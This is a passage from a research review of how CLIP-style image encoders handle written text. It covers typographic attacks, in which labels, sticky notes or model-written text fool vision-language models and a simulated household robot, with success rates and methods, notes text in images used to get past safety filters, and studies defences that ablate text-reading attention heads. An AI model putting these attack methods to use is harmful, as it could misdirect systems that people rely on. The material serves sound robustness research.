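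However, a score above chance is not enough to show that CLIP represents number or size. The number test has 80 labels, one for each combination of 20 fruits and four quantities, so random guessing succeeds 1.25% of the time. An encoder that recognised the fruit but could not count would still succeed 25% of the time by guessing the quantity. The same is true of the size test, which has four sizes.

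The direction test is also harder by design. Some of its 1,520 labels describe the same picture. For example, an apple to the right of a banana is also a banana to the left of an apple, but the two descriptions have separate labels. Even a perfect encoder would therefore choose the expected label only about half the time. Karki and colleagues attribute the weak result to web captions, which tend to be vague about direction. That may well be part of the reason, but the gap between direction and the other two tests overstates the difference in ability.

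### Larger encoders and more text

A much larger DINO model had some of the information that the 1B DINO lacked. Karki and colleagues compared DINO models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters, both trained on the same 2 billion images, and found that the larger one improved mainly on letters and word length. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion images, had clearer information about part of speech and meaning. Its deep layers also linked written words to photographs. It did better than the smaller DINO models on number, size and direction, but worse than CLIP. Because it had both more parameters and more training images, the comparison can't separate their effects.

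The researchers also tested 2B DINO models trained on images selected for containing text. A mild filter kept 50.3% of the images, and a strict one kept 1.3%, mostly documents, charts and tables. In the unfiltered model, the ability to recognise written words declined in the later layers. Filtering prevented this decline and slightly improved the link between words and pictures, but the gains were much smaller than those of the 7B model. The strict filter leaves only about 26 million of the 2 billion images, which also makes the training data much less varied, so the experiment may understate how much text in the training images can help.

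Receiving words as pixels does not by itself prevent a model from learning grammar. Karki and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar progression from surface form to meaning in PIXEL, a vision transformer trained as a language model on rendered text. PIXEL has to predict missing pieces of sentences, and grammar is useful for that task.

### Are there noun or verb units?

The part-of-speech probes don't show that any particular neuron, head or feature carries the information, or that CLIP uses it. Literature searches found no study that isolates a unit for nouns, verbs or adjectives in a vision encoder, although one may exist.

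The closest work found directions for word classes in the space that CLIP's images and captions share. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) passed about 112,000 nouns, 18,000 adjectives, 7,000 verbs and 4,000 adverbs through CLIP's text encoder. If $X_i$ holds the embeddings of class *i*, the method looks for a set of perpendicular directions $W_i$ that solves

$$W_i = \arg\max_{W^{\top}W = I}\ (1-\lambda)\,\lVert W^{\top}X_i\rVert^2 - \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert W^{\top}X_j\rVert^2$$

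The first term rewards directions along which words of the chosen class have large values, and the second penalises large values for words of other classes. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no iterative training.

They then used these directions to control an image generator. Given an artist's name, the generator normally produced an unpredictable mixture of portraits of the artist and pictures in the artist's style. It produced the style when the noun directions were removed from the embedding, and portraits when the adjective directions were removed. Classifying images within the learned subspaces also raised a base-size CLIP's accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets.

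The results show that the noun and adjective directions separate what something is from how it looks. This is a difference in meaning, not grammar, though it tends to go with word class. An artist's name is grammatically only a noun, so if the directions encoded grammar, removing everything specific to nouns should have left very little, but it left a recognisable style.

CLIP handles some word classes better than others. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested whether CLIP matches a sentence to the picture that fits it rather than to one that doesn't. CLIP was right 88.8% of the time when the pictures differed in the sentence's object, 86.9% for the subject and 81.5% for the verb. The lower accuracy on verbs could be because actions are hard to recognise in a still picture, which would not require CLIP to represent verbs as a class.

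Sparse features let researchers look for grammatical units more directly. The "dog" and "cat" features in *Sparse CLIP* respond to photographs, logos and written text. A noun feature would be recognizable in such a model because the words that activate it most would share a word class but not a topic. To show that it was a unit of the image encoder, researchers would also need to test it on rendered words with matched spellings and see what changes when they ablate it.

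### Attributes and word order

Even without units for nouns and verbs, an encoder might represent how the parts of a scene fit together. Researchers usually test this through binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object. CLIP often fails to distinguish "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". It would fail in exactly this way if an embedding were just a sum of concepts:

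$$v = v_{\text{orange}} + v_{\text{square}} + v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{triangle}}$$

Both captions contain the same four words, so they would get the same embedding. Researchers call this a bag-of-words representation.

An image's embedding is fairly close to the sum of the embeddings of its parts. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the embeddings of its object and background. Over 300,000 composites, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a base-size CLIP, 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.66 for DINOv2. Some of this similarity may arise because CLIP's image embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. A similarity of 0.82 also leaves about a third of the embedding's squared length unexplained by the sum, and that remainder could hold information about how the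 parts combine.

One proposed cause of binding errors is that single neurons respond to several attributes. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, studied a large CLIP transformer with 500 images of coloured shapes. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. When two attributes shared more neurons, the embeddings of images with those attributes tended to be closer together and easier to confuse. However, the correlation was weak, and confusing a circle with a square is a different mistake from a binding error, such as giving the circle the square's colour.

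In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) give stronger evidence that CLIP's image embeddings contain binding information that its matching score does not use. They had CLIP choose between the correct caption for a two-object scene and one with the attributes swapped. They also trained linear probes on the image embeddings to predict the attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube, and tested them on combinations not seen in training.

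| Scenes | CLIP's choice of caption (chance 0.50) | Probe on image embedding | Chance for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: simple coloured shapes | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR: animals, with attributes tied to left or right | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE: animals, with attributes in random positions | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Chance is too low a baseline for the probes in the table, because a probe can beat it even when the encoder has no binding information. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such an encoder to recognise which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and a probe on its image embeddings scored 0.66. CLIP's 0.96 is well above this stricter baseline.

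Accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 in crowded scenes, so image embeddings hold less binding information as the number of objects grows. The researchers got better results when they trained a classifier to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, a task that requires both colour and shape. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own matching of images with captions was no better than guessing.

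If both encoders represent binding but in different ways, a simple conversion between them should improve matching. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and learned one matrix *A*, which changes the matching score from $u \cdot v$ to $u \cdot (Av)$. They trained it with swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to 0.94–0.97 on the three sets of scenes. Since the matrix can only rearrange what the embeddings contain, the binding information must already have been there. The model became slightly worse at classifying single objects.

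The same matrix method, trained on ordinary photographs and captions, also improved accuracy on word-order tests. On a test with reordered captions, accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.81. But reordered captions often sound unnatural, so the matrix could learn to score them lower regardless of the image. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, accuracy on swapped words rose only from 0.62 to 0.74. This smaller gain is probably a better measure of how much the method helps CLIP relate sentence structure to a picture.

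Retraining CLIP itself shows a similar gap between word order and attributes. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) improved CLIP's word-order score by 21.9% but its attribute score by only 5.8%.

Part of the problem with spatial relations lies in the text encoder. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) applied the same probe to CLIP's caption embeddings and to counts of the words in each caption. On spatial relations, the word counts scored 0.359 and CLIP's embeddings only 0.066. If the caption embeddings contain little information about left and right, there is little benefit in the image encoder representing those directions. This could help explain why CLIP did poorly on Karki and colleagues' direction test, even though that test doesn't use the text encoder.

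Image encoders can learn a more basic kind of binding, grouping the parts of an object together, without training on captions. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. The probes were right 90.2% of the time for a large DINOv2, 82.9% for CLIP and 76.3% for MAE, compared with 72.6% for always answering "no". On Karki and colleagues' scale, with 72.6% as chance, these results score 0.64, 0.38 and 0.14. Removing this information from the activations made performance worse, so the encoder seems to use it.

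Even this grouping works mostly over short distances. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that in both DINO and CLIP, the further apart two patches are, the harder it is to identify them as parts of the same object. The weaker signal that remains at long distances tracks the kind of object, so the encoder is more likely to treat two separate dogs as one object than a dog and a chair.

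## How easily does written text mislead a model?

CLIP can recognise a Granny Smith apple, but it classifies the apple as an iPod if someone attaches a paper label marked "iPod". OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the 2021 post that announced Goh and colleagues' findings, calls this a typographic attack. An attacker adds written words to a scene or image, and the model classifies it by the words instead of the object. The attacker needs only a pen and paper and no access to the model, whereas many other ways of fooling an image classifier require a computer to work out which pixels to change.

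In zero-shot classification, a small change in the image's embedding can be enough to flip the answer. The original CLIP models multiply each cosine similarity by about 100 before turning the similarities into probabilities, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.01. With only two labels, a label that leads by Δ gets the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100\Delta}}$$

Here is how a label on the apple might change the result, with invented similarities:

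| Picture | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Probability of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.26 | 0.23 | 95% |
| Apple with a faint label | 0.255 | 0.255 | 50% |
| Apple with a clear label | 0.25 | 0.28 | 5% |

The clear label raises the image's similarity to "iPod" by 0.05 and lowers its similarity to "apple" by 0.01, and CLIP's output goes from 95% apple to 95% iPod. Multiplying the similarities by 100 doesn't change which label scores highest, but it turns a small lead into a high probability. Small gaps are also normal for CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) measured similarities in simulated household scenes of 0.28 to 0.30 between a named object and its name, and 0.17 to 0.25 for other objects.

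### Attacks on ImageNet photographs

Goh and colleagues automated such attacks to measure how often they work. They printed the same text at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's top category to the target category. They did not count photographs that the model already put in that category. Without added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

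| Target category | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached 97%. These rates don't describe the effect of an average word, because the researchers selected words that worked. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that respond strongly to particular text, and "shark" by trying short category names.

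Goh and colleagues obtained these figures with a linear classifier trained on the image encoder's output, so there were no label texts for the added words to match. "Trash" also shares almost no letters with "waste container". The word must have moved the embedding towards photographs of waste containers, which suggests that its meaning played a part. But some photographs of bins have "trash" written on them, so the classifier may partly have learned to use the lettering.

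One published example also suggests that the meaning of the text affects the model's output. Printing "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua lowered the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised that of "pizza" to 83.7%. The next most likely categories included pretzel, broccoli and hot dog, none of which appeared in the picture or the text.

### Handwritten notes in real photographs

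Text pasted over a digital image eight times is a harsher test than a single note on a table, so Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed real objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took 1,162 photographs, with 660 objects and 206 words. The team also made two edited versions of every photograph, one with the writing covered in the colour of the note and one with the handwriting replaced by the same word in a printed font.

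They tested 99 image encoders, each of which had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed text by 36. The average hides large differences:

| Encoder (% correct) | Writing covered | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RN50x4 | 98.2 | 32.9 | 26.4 |
| OpenAI's large transformer, higher resolution | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
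| OpenCLIP base-size transformer, LAION-2B data | 98.7 | 69.2 | 52.3 |
| SigLIP base-size transformer | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| OpenCLIP base-size transformer, 128 million training samples | 88.1 | 89.8 | 90.7 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first two encoders usually follow the note rather than the object. The last encoder is unaffected, probably because it can't read. Park and colleagues found that the ability to match written captions appears only after about 200 million training samples. Thirteen of the 99 encoders had trained on 128 million samples or fewer, and handwriting changed their accuracy by less than two points. Without them, the average drop would rise to about 30 points, a better estimate for encoders that people would actually use.

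Training data also affects how easily text misleads a model. The OpenCLIP team trained base-size transformers of the same design on different datasets, and their accuracy on the handwritten notes ranged from 68% to 92%. Some of that range may come from the amount of training, because the more robust models had also seen far fewer samples. But the selection of images also matters. With the same number of samples, a model trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.7%, while one trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches scored 71.2%. CLIP may give high ratings to pictures that contain words from their captions, in which case the filter would select data that teaches a model to rely on text.

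Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relationship between an encoder's size and its robustness. Transformers with smaller patches tended to be less robust, perhaps because they can resolve smaller letters. Larger notes misled the models more. Among encoders with over 90% accuracy when the notes were covered, the printed and handwritten versions gave the same outcome for about 85% of the photographs. When the outcomes differed, the printed word was usually what fooled the model. Digital text is therefore a reasonable substitute for handwriting in experiments, though it somewhat exaggerates the effect.

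The test also makes attacks more likely to succeed because the written word is always one of the possible answers. An application that sorts pictures into fixed categories may have no category called "taxi". In Lemesle and colleagues' experiment, added words changed CLIP's answer much less often when they were not among the labels.

### The Stroop test

People are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour of a word when the word names a different colour (the Stroop effect). Goh and colleagues gave CLIP images of such words and found a very high error rate. A person can take longer on a harder image, but CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image, so the conflict can only show up as errors or lower confidence.

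Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, measured the effect using colour words. When the words were on a white background, CLIP gave the colour of the letters for 16.7% of images and the colour named by the word for 81.1%. They then made 495,000 images in which the word, the letters and the background all indicated different colours. CLIP gave the colour named by the word for 59.5% of these, the background colour for 38.0% and the colour of the letters for only 2.4%.

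CLIP correctly named the colour of simple shapes on a coloured background 83% of the time when the shape wasn't black, white or grey, so its difficulty is not a general inability to name colours. It almost never chose black, white or grey when the background had a stronger colour, which also accounts for some of the errors in the word test.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* tests CLIP and SigLIP 2 on ten colour words printed in ten ink colours. When ink and word conflicted, CLIP picked the right sentence about the word 97.8% of the time but the right sentence about the ink only 20% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP 2 scored 100% on the word and about 5–6% on the ink. When scrambled strings such as "GRIV" replaced the colour words, CLIP gave the right ink colour about 78% of the time. The encoder therefore does pick up the ink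 colour, but a readable colour word overrides it.

The same study looked for the cause in CLIP's embedding space. The vectors for the written words were about twice as long as those for the ink colours. The ink vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79, so swapping one for another changes the embedding less. When the researchers subtracted the vector for one written word and added the vector for another, the embedding matched the new word better than the old one in every case. Swapping ink vectors worked in only 37% of cases. The researchers warn that their method may miss some colour information if CLIP spreads it over many dimensions, so the true imbalance could be smaller.

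CLIP doesn't always favour the written word in more natural pictures. In two generated examples, it favoured the word for a red "EXIT" sign but the colour for a green "STOP" sign. The researchers attribute this to how prominent the text and the colour are, but a handful of pictures is too few to confirm that.

### Is the object still in the embedding?

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that when written text leads a model to call an apple an iPod, the encoder still has information about the apple as well as the text. On this view, the question or answer options given to the model determine which information it uses.

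Researchers printed the name of a random wrong category on each of 500 ImageNet photographs. CLIP first had to choose between two labels. For a picture of a cat with the word "dog" on it, these were "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". When the researchers added two longer labels, "an image of a cat with the word dog written on top of it" and the equivalent for a dog, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points for a base-size CLIP and by 58 for a large one.

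A simple model shows how this could happen even if the word has more influence than the object. Suppose that the image embedding is 0.6 times a "dog" direction, from the text, plus 0.4 times a perpendicular "cat" direction, from the animal. Suppose also that the text encoder represents the longer label as an equal mixture of the two directions, scaled to length one. Leaving out the image's own length, which is the same for every label, the scores are:

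| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| A cat | 0.40 |
| A dog | 0.60 |
| A cat with the word "dog" | (0.6 + 0.4)/√2 = 0.71 |

With the short labels, CLIP picks whichever of the two directions is stronger. The longer label matches both, so in this model it scores higher than "a dog" whenever the object's strength is more than about 0.41 times the word's. CLIP can therefore give the right answer even when the word is considerably stronger, as long as the object is still clearly represented.

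The experiment is good evidence that information about the object remains in the embedding. It is less useful for preventing attacks, because whoever writes the longer labels has to know which word is in the picture.

The Stroop results also limit this argument. Arias and colleagues tried five prompts, including "The word is written in {} font" and "The color of the background is {}", with a colour name in place of the brackets. No prompt led to more than 2.4% of answers giving the colour of the letters. Even when the prompt was about the background, 60% of answers gave the written colour. None of these prompts named both the word and the ink, so the test differs from Cheng's. But changing the prompt can only help if the encoder holds enough information about the right answer, and it seems to encode ink colour more weakly than objects.

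### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass the output of an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of these models their photographs and asked them to choose between the object and the word on the note.

| Model (% correct) | Writing covered | Handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
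| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both LLaVA models use the OpenAI transformer that scored 33.9% on its own, yet the larger LLaVA model was right 84.9% of the time. Its language model must be getting enough information about the object from the encoder to identify it despite the note. This supports Cheng and colleagues, but LLaVA receives the vectors for all the image patches, and the object may be easier to recover from these than from the single whole-image vector that CLIP uses for matching.

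Larger language models usually did better within a model family, but the 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, so size explains only part of the difference.

A more robust encoder doesn't necessarily make the whole system more robust. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA 1.5 with an encoder that loses 25 points to handwritten notes, compared with 65 for the usual encoder. The new system scored 45.5% on images with notes, while the original scored 54.7%. It also did worse on images without notes, at 89.7% against 97.2%, so the drop was about the same in both systems. The team tried only one small language model and did not tune the training for the new encoder, which may have put that encoder at a disadvantage.

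The effect extends beyond naming objects. Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5 on four kinds of question, using pictures with wrong answers printed on them. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 35.6% for naming objects, from 89.5% to 59.5% for colours, from 74.4% to 40.0% for counting, and from 88.3% to 45.7% for questions that need common sense.

Averaged over the four tasks, the added text lowered LLaVA's accuracy by about 42 percentage points. The drop shrank to 32 points when the prompt told the model to focus on visual aspects such as colour and shape, and to 18 when the model first had to describe the picture in detail. A description gives the language model written information about the object to weigh against the misleading word, which may be why it helps more than an instruction alone.

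Simple warnings often fail to stop written text from misleading a model. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. In the 2026 Stroop study, Qwen2-VL named the ink colour in 31% of images where the word and ink colour conflicted when it was told to ignore the word, but in 60% when it was only asked for the ink colour. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may draw the model's attention to it. Accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% over a wider set of prompts, so a score from a single prompt is a poor measure of what such a model can do.

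Newer models resist a single unrelated word quite well, but text written for the particular picture misleads them much more. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models on the handwritten notes and on two harder collections. In the first of these, SceneTAP, a language model plans misleading text that fits naturally into the scene. In the second, a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each image.

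| Model (% correct under attack) | Handwritten notes | Text that fits the scene | Text written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

The collections contain different questions, so their columns are not directly comparable. But the difficulty of the questions explains only a small part of the error. On a sample drawn equally from the three sources, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% accuracy on the original images and 57.1% after the text was added.

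Lu and colleagues used that sample to test what makes the text misleading. Blurring it, rotating it slightly or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing its content raised accuracy to 86.6%. They conclude that meaning matters more than appearance, but the second group of changes included deleting the text, and the first left it mostly readable. The comparison therefore supports only the weaker claim that text must be readable to mislead a model.

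In their second, more informative experiment, they replaced the misleading text with other words, some relevant to the question and some not. Accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with relevant words that contradicted the picture than with relevant words that matched it. Irrelevant words did little harm, whether or not they matched the picture. Written text seems to mislead these models mainly when it offers a possible answer to the question.

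There is less evidence about the largest recent models. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) reports that multimodal models remain highly susceptible to the Stroop effect when the question appears inside the image, even though their scores on ordinary colour tests have improved. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 to copy 15-by-15 grids. When the filled cells were "#" characters and the empty ones were dots, the models' F1 scores for finding filled cells were 83%, 84% and 63%. When the same grids used black and white squares, the scores fell to 30%, 39% and 29%. Both versions were images, so the models were much better at locating characters than plain shapes.

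This doesn't show that the models would call an apple an iPod. A model can be very good at reading and still ignore misleading text, as GPT-4o's result on the handwritten notes suggests. Levental used only fifteen grids, and all three companies' models have improved since. A fair test of today's best models would use text written for each picture, because single unrelated words had little effect on the best models of 2024 and 2025.

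Researchers have also tested text in images as a way around models' safety filters, for example in *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026).

### From a wrong label to a wrong action

A robot that relies on an image encoder can act on the encoder's mistakes. Iranmanesh and Liu cite an earlier study, CHAI, in which misleading signs redirected a real robotic vehicle in more than 87% of trials. The attackers had optimised both the wording and the appearance of the signs. Iranmanesh and Liu asked whether a plain printed sticker could make a household robot fetch the wrong object.

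The researchers tested an existing robot agent in a simulated home, where it had to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to a given place and put it down. The agent's original object detector does not respond to writing, so they added CLIP to make the final identification. CLIP compared a crop of each detected object with the target's name, and any object that scored above 0.28 received the target's label. The results therefore apply to robots that use CLIP in this way, not to the original agent. The researchers also report fooling EmbCLIP, an existing navigation agent built on CLIP.

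In each trial, the researchers placed a sticker with the target's name on a surface along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object. The simulation had 1,199 tasks, but even without stickers the robot completed only 10 of them. In another 49, it failed only at putting the object down. They used only these 59 tasks because a failure in the others could have been caused by either the sticker or the robot's own limitations.

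The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 tasks, or 67.8%. With so few trials, the rate for similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. In 37 cases it picked up the sticker itself. In the other three it picked up a knife in front of the sticker, because the writing was visible in the background of the crop. In seven of the ten tasks that the robot could normally complete, it delivered the wrong item to the destination.

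The robot's memory made the errors worse. Once CLIP had labelled the sticker as the target, the robot stored that label in a three-dimensional map of the home and did not check it again. In several trials it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then returned to pick it up because of the stored label.

In the 19 unsuccessful attacks, the sticker never scored above 0.28, usually because the robot saw it from a poor angle, something blocked the view, or the crop cut off the text. A threshold high enough to reject the stickers in the successful attacks would also have rejected the objects the robot was supposed to fetch, because both scored between 0.28 and 0.30.

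## Which attention heads carry written text, and can they be switched off?

A higher threshold can't keep out misleading stickers, so a defence has to reduce the influence of the writing before CLIP computes the score. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) does this by finding the attention heads that pass written text to the class token and switching them off. The paper covers five OpenCLIP transformers, from a base-size model to one with more than a billion parameters.

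### Where text reaches the class token

The researchers took photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a wrong category at a random place on each. They trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word.

The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The word probe did poorly through the first half of every model, then improved abruptly and was more than 99% accurate at the final layer. This shows that most of the information about the word reaches the class token late and within a few layers. The probe had only 100 words to tell apart, so its accuracy doesn't show that the class token holds exact spellings.

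Both probes tended to improve after a layer's attention heads and get worse after its neurons. Only attention can bring information from the image patches to the class token, so Hufe and colleagues looked for the cause among the heads.

They took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and printed text along the bottom, covering the two lowest rows of patches. They then scored each head by how much of the class token's attention to the image fell on those rows:

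$$T_h = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{text}} a_i^h(x)}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}} a_i^h(x)}$$

Here $a_i^h(x)$ is the attention from the class token to position *i* of image *x* in head *h*. The formula leaves out the class token's attention to itself. Suppose a head puts 0.40 of its attention on the class token, 0.45 on the text and 0.15 on the rest of the image. This image adds 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 to the head's score. If the text covers 2 of the image's 14 rows of patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would get 2/14 = 0.14.

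In the base-size model, most heads showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the model, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. The word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers that contain these heads.

A head could also get a high score by always attending to the bottom of the picture. That probably doesn't fully explain the score of the top-scoring head in the base-size model. On ImageNet-100, where words were added in random places, this head attended more to images that contained a word. It also attended strongly to some of the original photographs, which contained watermarks or copyright tags. When there is little text, the class token mostly attends to itself in this head, so it takes in little information from the image.

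### Selecting and ablating the heads

Hufe and colleagues ranked all the heads by score and tested them in order, ablating each one along with the heads already selected. If this did not improve accuracy on photographs with added words, they skipped the head. If it did, they added the head to the selection, unless the total loss on ordinary photographs had reached one percentage point, in which case they ended the search. They also stopped after ten skips in a row.

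This selected 8 heads in the base-size model and 24 to 29 in each of the others. The paper reports these as 4.5% to 10.1% of each model's heads, but it calculates the percentages using 12 heads per layer. The large model, which has the highest percentage, has 16 per layer, so its 29 heads are about 7.6% of its total.

The ablation sets to zero what these heads add to the class token. They continue to update the vectors of the image patches.

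To test whether the heads cause the problem, the researchers also varied how much each one takes from the image. They set the class token's attention to itself to a value α and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the remainder:

$$a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} a_j}$$

In the example above, α starts at 0.40. Raising it to 0.80 lowers the attention to the text from 0.45 to 0.15, and at α = 1 the head takes nothing from the image. Raising α made the added words less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. (A figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the equation and the written results both support the direction given here.) Changing the words' effect in both directions is stronger evidence than ablation alone.

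Although the researchers chose the heads using digitally printed words, the ablation also improved accuracy on images with words on sticky notes. Accuracy rose by 12 to 17 percentage points on RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 attacked images in 100 categories. It rose by 9 to 31 points on Materzyńska and colleagues' 180 photographs and by 15 to 22 on another set of 110. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs changed by less than one point in every model. The largest losses were on other tasks in the large model, where accuracy fell by 1.7 points for types of aircraft and 1.2 for dishes of food.

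### Skin lesions

The same team tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of the large model that other researchers had adapted to diagnose skin lesions. They wrote misleading diagnoses on images from four collections.

| Collection (% correct) | No added text | Text added | Text added, heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 84.1 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
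| HAM10k | 35.7 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

The ablation recovered 88% of the lost accuracy on the first collection but only 31% on the last. On images without added text, it changed accuracy by −0.3 to +4.5 points. The team selected the heads on ISIC2019, so the other three rows test whether the same heads work on new collections. In BCN20k and HAM10k, the task is to choose one of several diagnoses. The model does this poorly even without an attack, so the defence does not make it fit for that use.

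### What the heads pass on

Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what information it takes. A head could attend strongly to a word and pass on only the colour behind it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the heads' outputs.

They trained a sparse dictionary for each head in the last fifth of the layers. If $x_h$ is the output of head *h*, the features and the prediction made from them are

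$$z = \sigma\big([W_1x_1,\ \dots,\ W_Hx_H] + b\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b'$$

Each $W_h$ receives the output of only one head, so each feature belongs to one head. The function σ keeps the 128 strongest features, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ uses them to predict *o*, the combined output of all the heads in the layer. When the researchers trained a single dictionary on all the heads, a feature's main head typically supplied only 10% to 14% of it, compared with the 6% to 8% expected by chance. Separate dictionaries avoid this mixing, but their prediction error is 17% to 23% higher.

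The first of their two scores for finding text-reading heads is the Clarity Score. For a feature *c*, it is the average similarity between the CLIP embeddings $u_1,\dots,u_N$ of the images that activate the feature most:

$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(u_i, u_j)$$

A feature for Siamese cats scores high because the images that activate it look alike. Another feature responds to the words "Tamron" and "Tabor" on otherwise unrelated pictures, so it scores low. The researchers average the scores of each head's features and select heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. This requires no category labels or images with added text.

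The second score, for text attribution, measures whether a feature gets its activity from the text. Let $g_j$ be how well the information at position *j* matches the feature. The head's total for the feature is $b_c = \sum_j a_j g_j$. Attention weights come from a softmax, which forces them to add up to one, so extra attention to one position takes attention away from the others. Increasing the raw attention score $s_j$ of one position therefore changes the total at the rate

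$$\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b_c)$$

This is positive when the position matches the feature better than the weighted average does. The text attribution score compares the average positive value over the text patches, $P_{\text{text}}$, with the average over the other patches, $P_{\text{other}}$:

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{P_{\text{text}}}{P_{\text{text}} + P_{\text{other}}}$$

For example, consider an image with three patches, ignoring the class token:

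| Patch | Attention | Match with the feature | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.32 |
| Object | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.44 |

The head's total is 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2, so the text patch gets 0.4 × (3.0 − 2.2) = 0.32. The other two average 0.06, with negative values counted as zero. The score is 0.32/0.38 = 0.84. The text and the object receive equal attention here, so you could not tell from attention weights alone that the feature depends more on the text.

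### Why the two scores agree

In the last fifth of the layers, heads with high text attribution tend to have low clarity, even though text attribution is computed from gradients and clarity from similarities between images. CLIP's embeddings mostly group pictures by what they show. A text feature responds to product labels, watermarks and the numerals on clocks, and these pictures have little in common apart from the writing. A head with many such features therefore has low clarity and high text attribution. In early layers, the two scores show no consistent relationship. The class token has received little text there, so other differences between heads probably affect clarity more.

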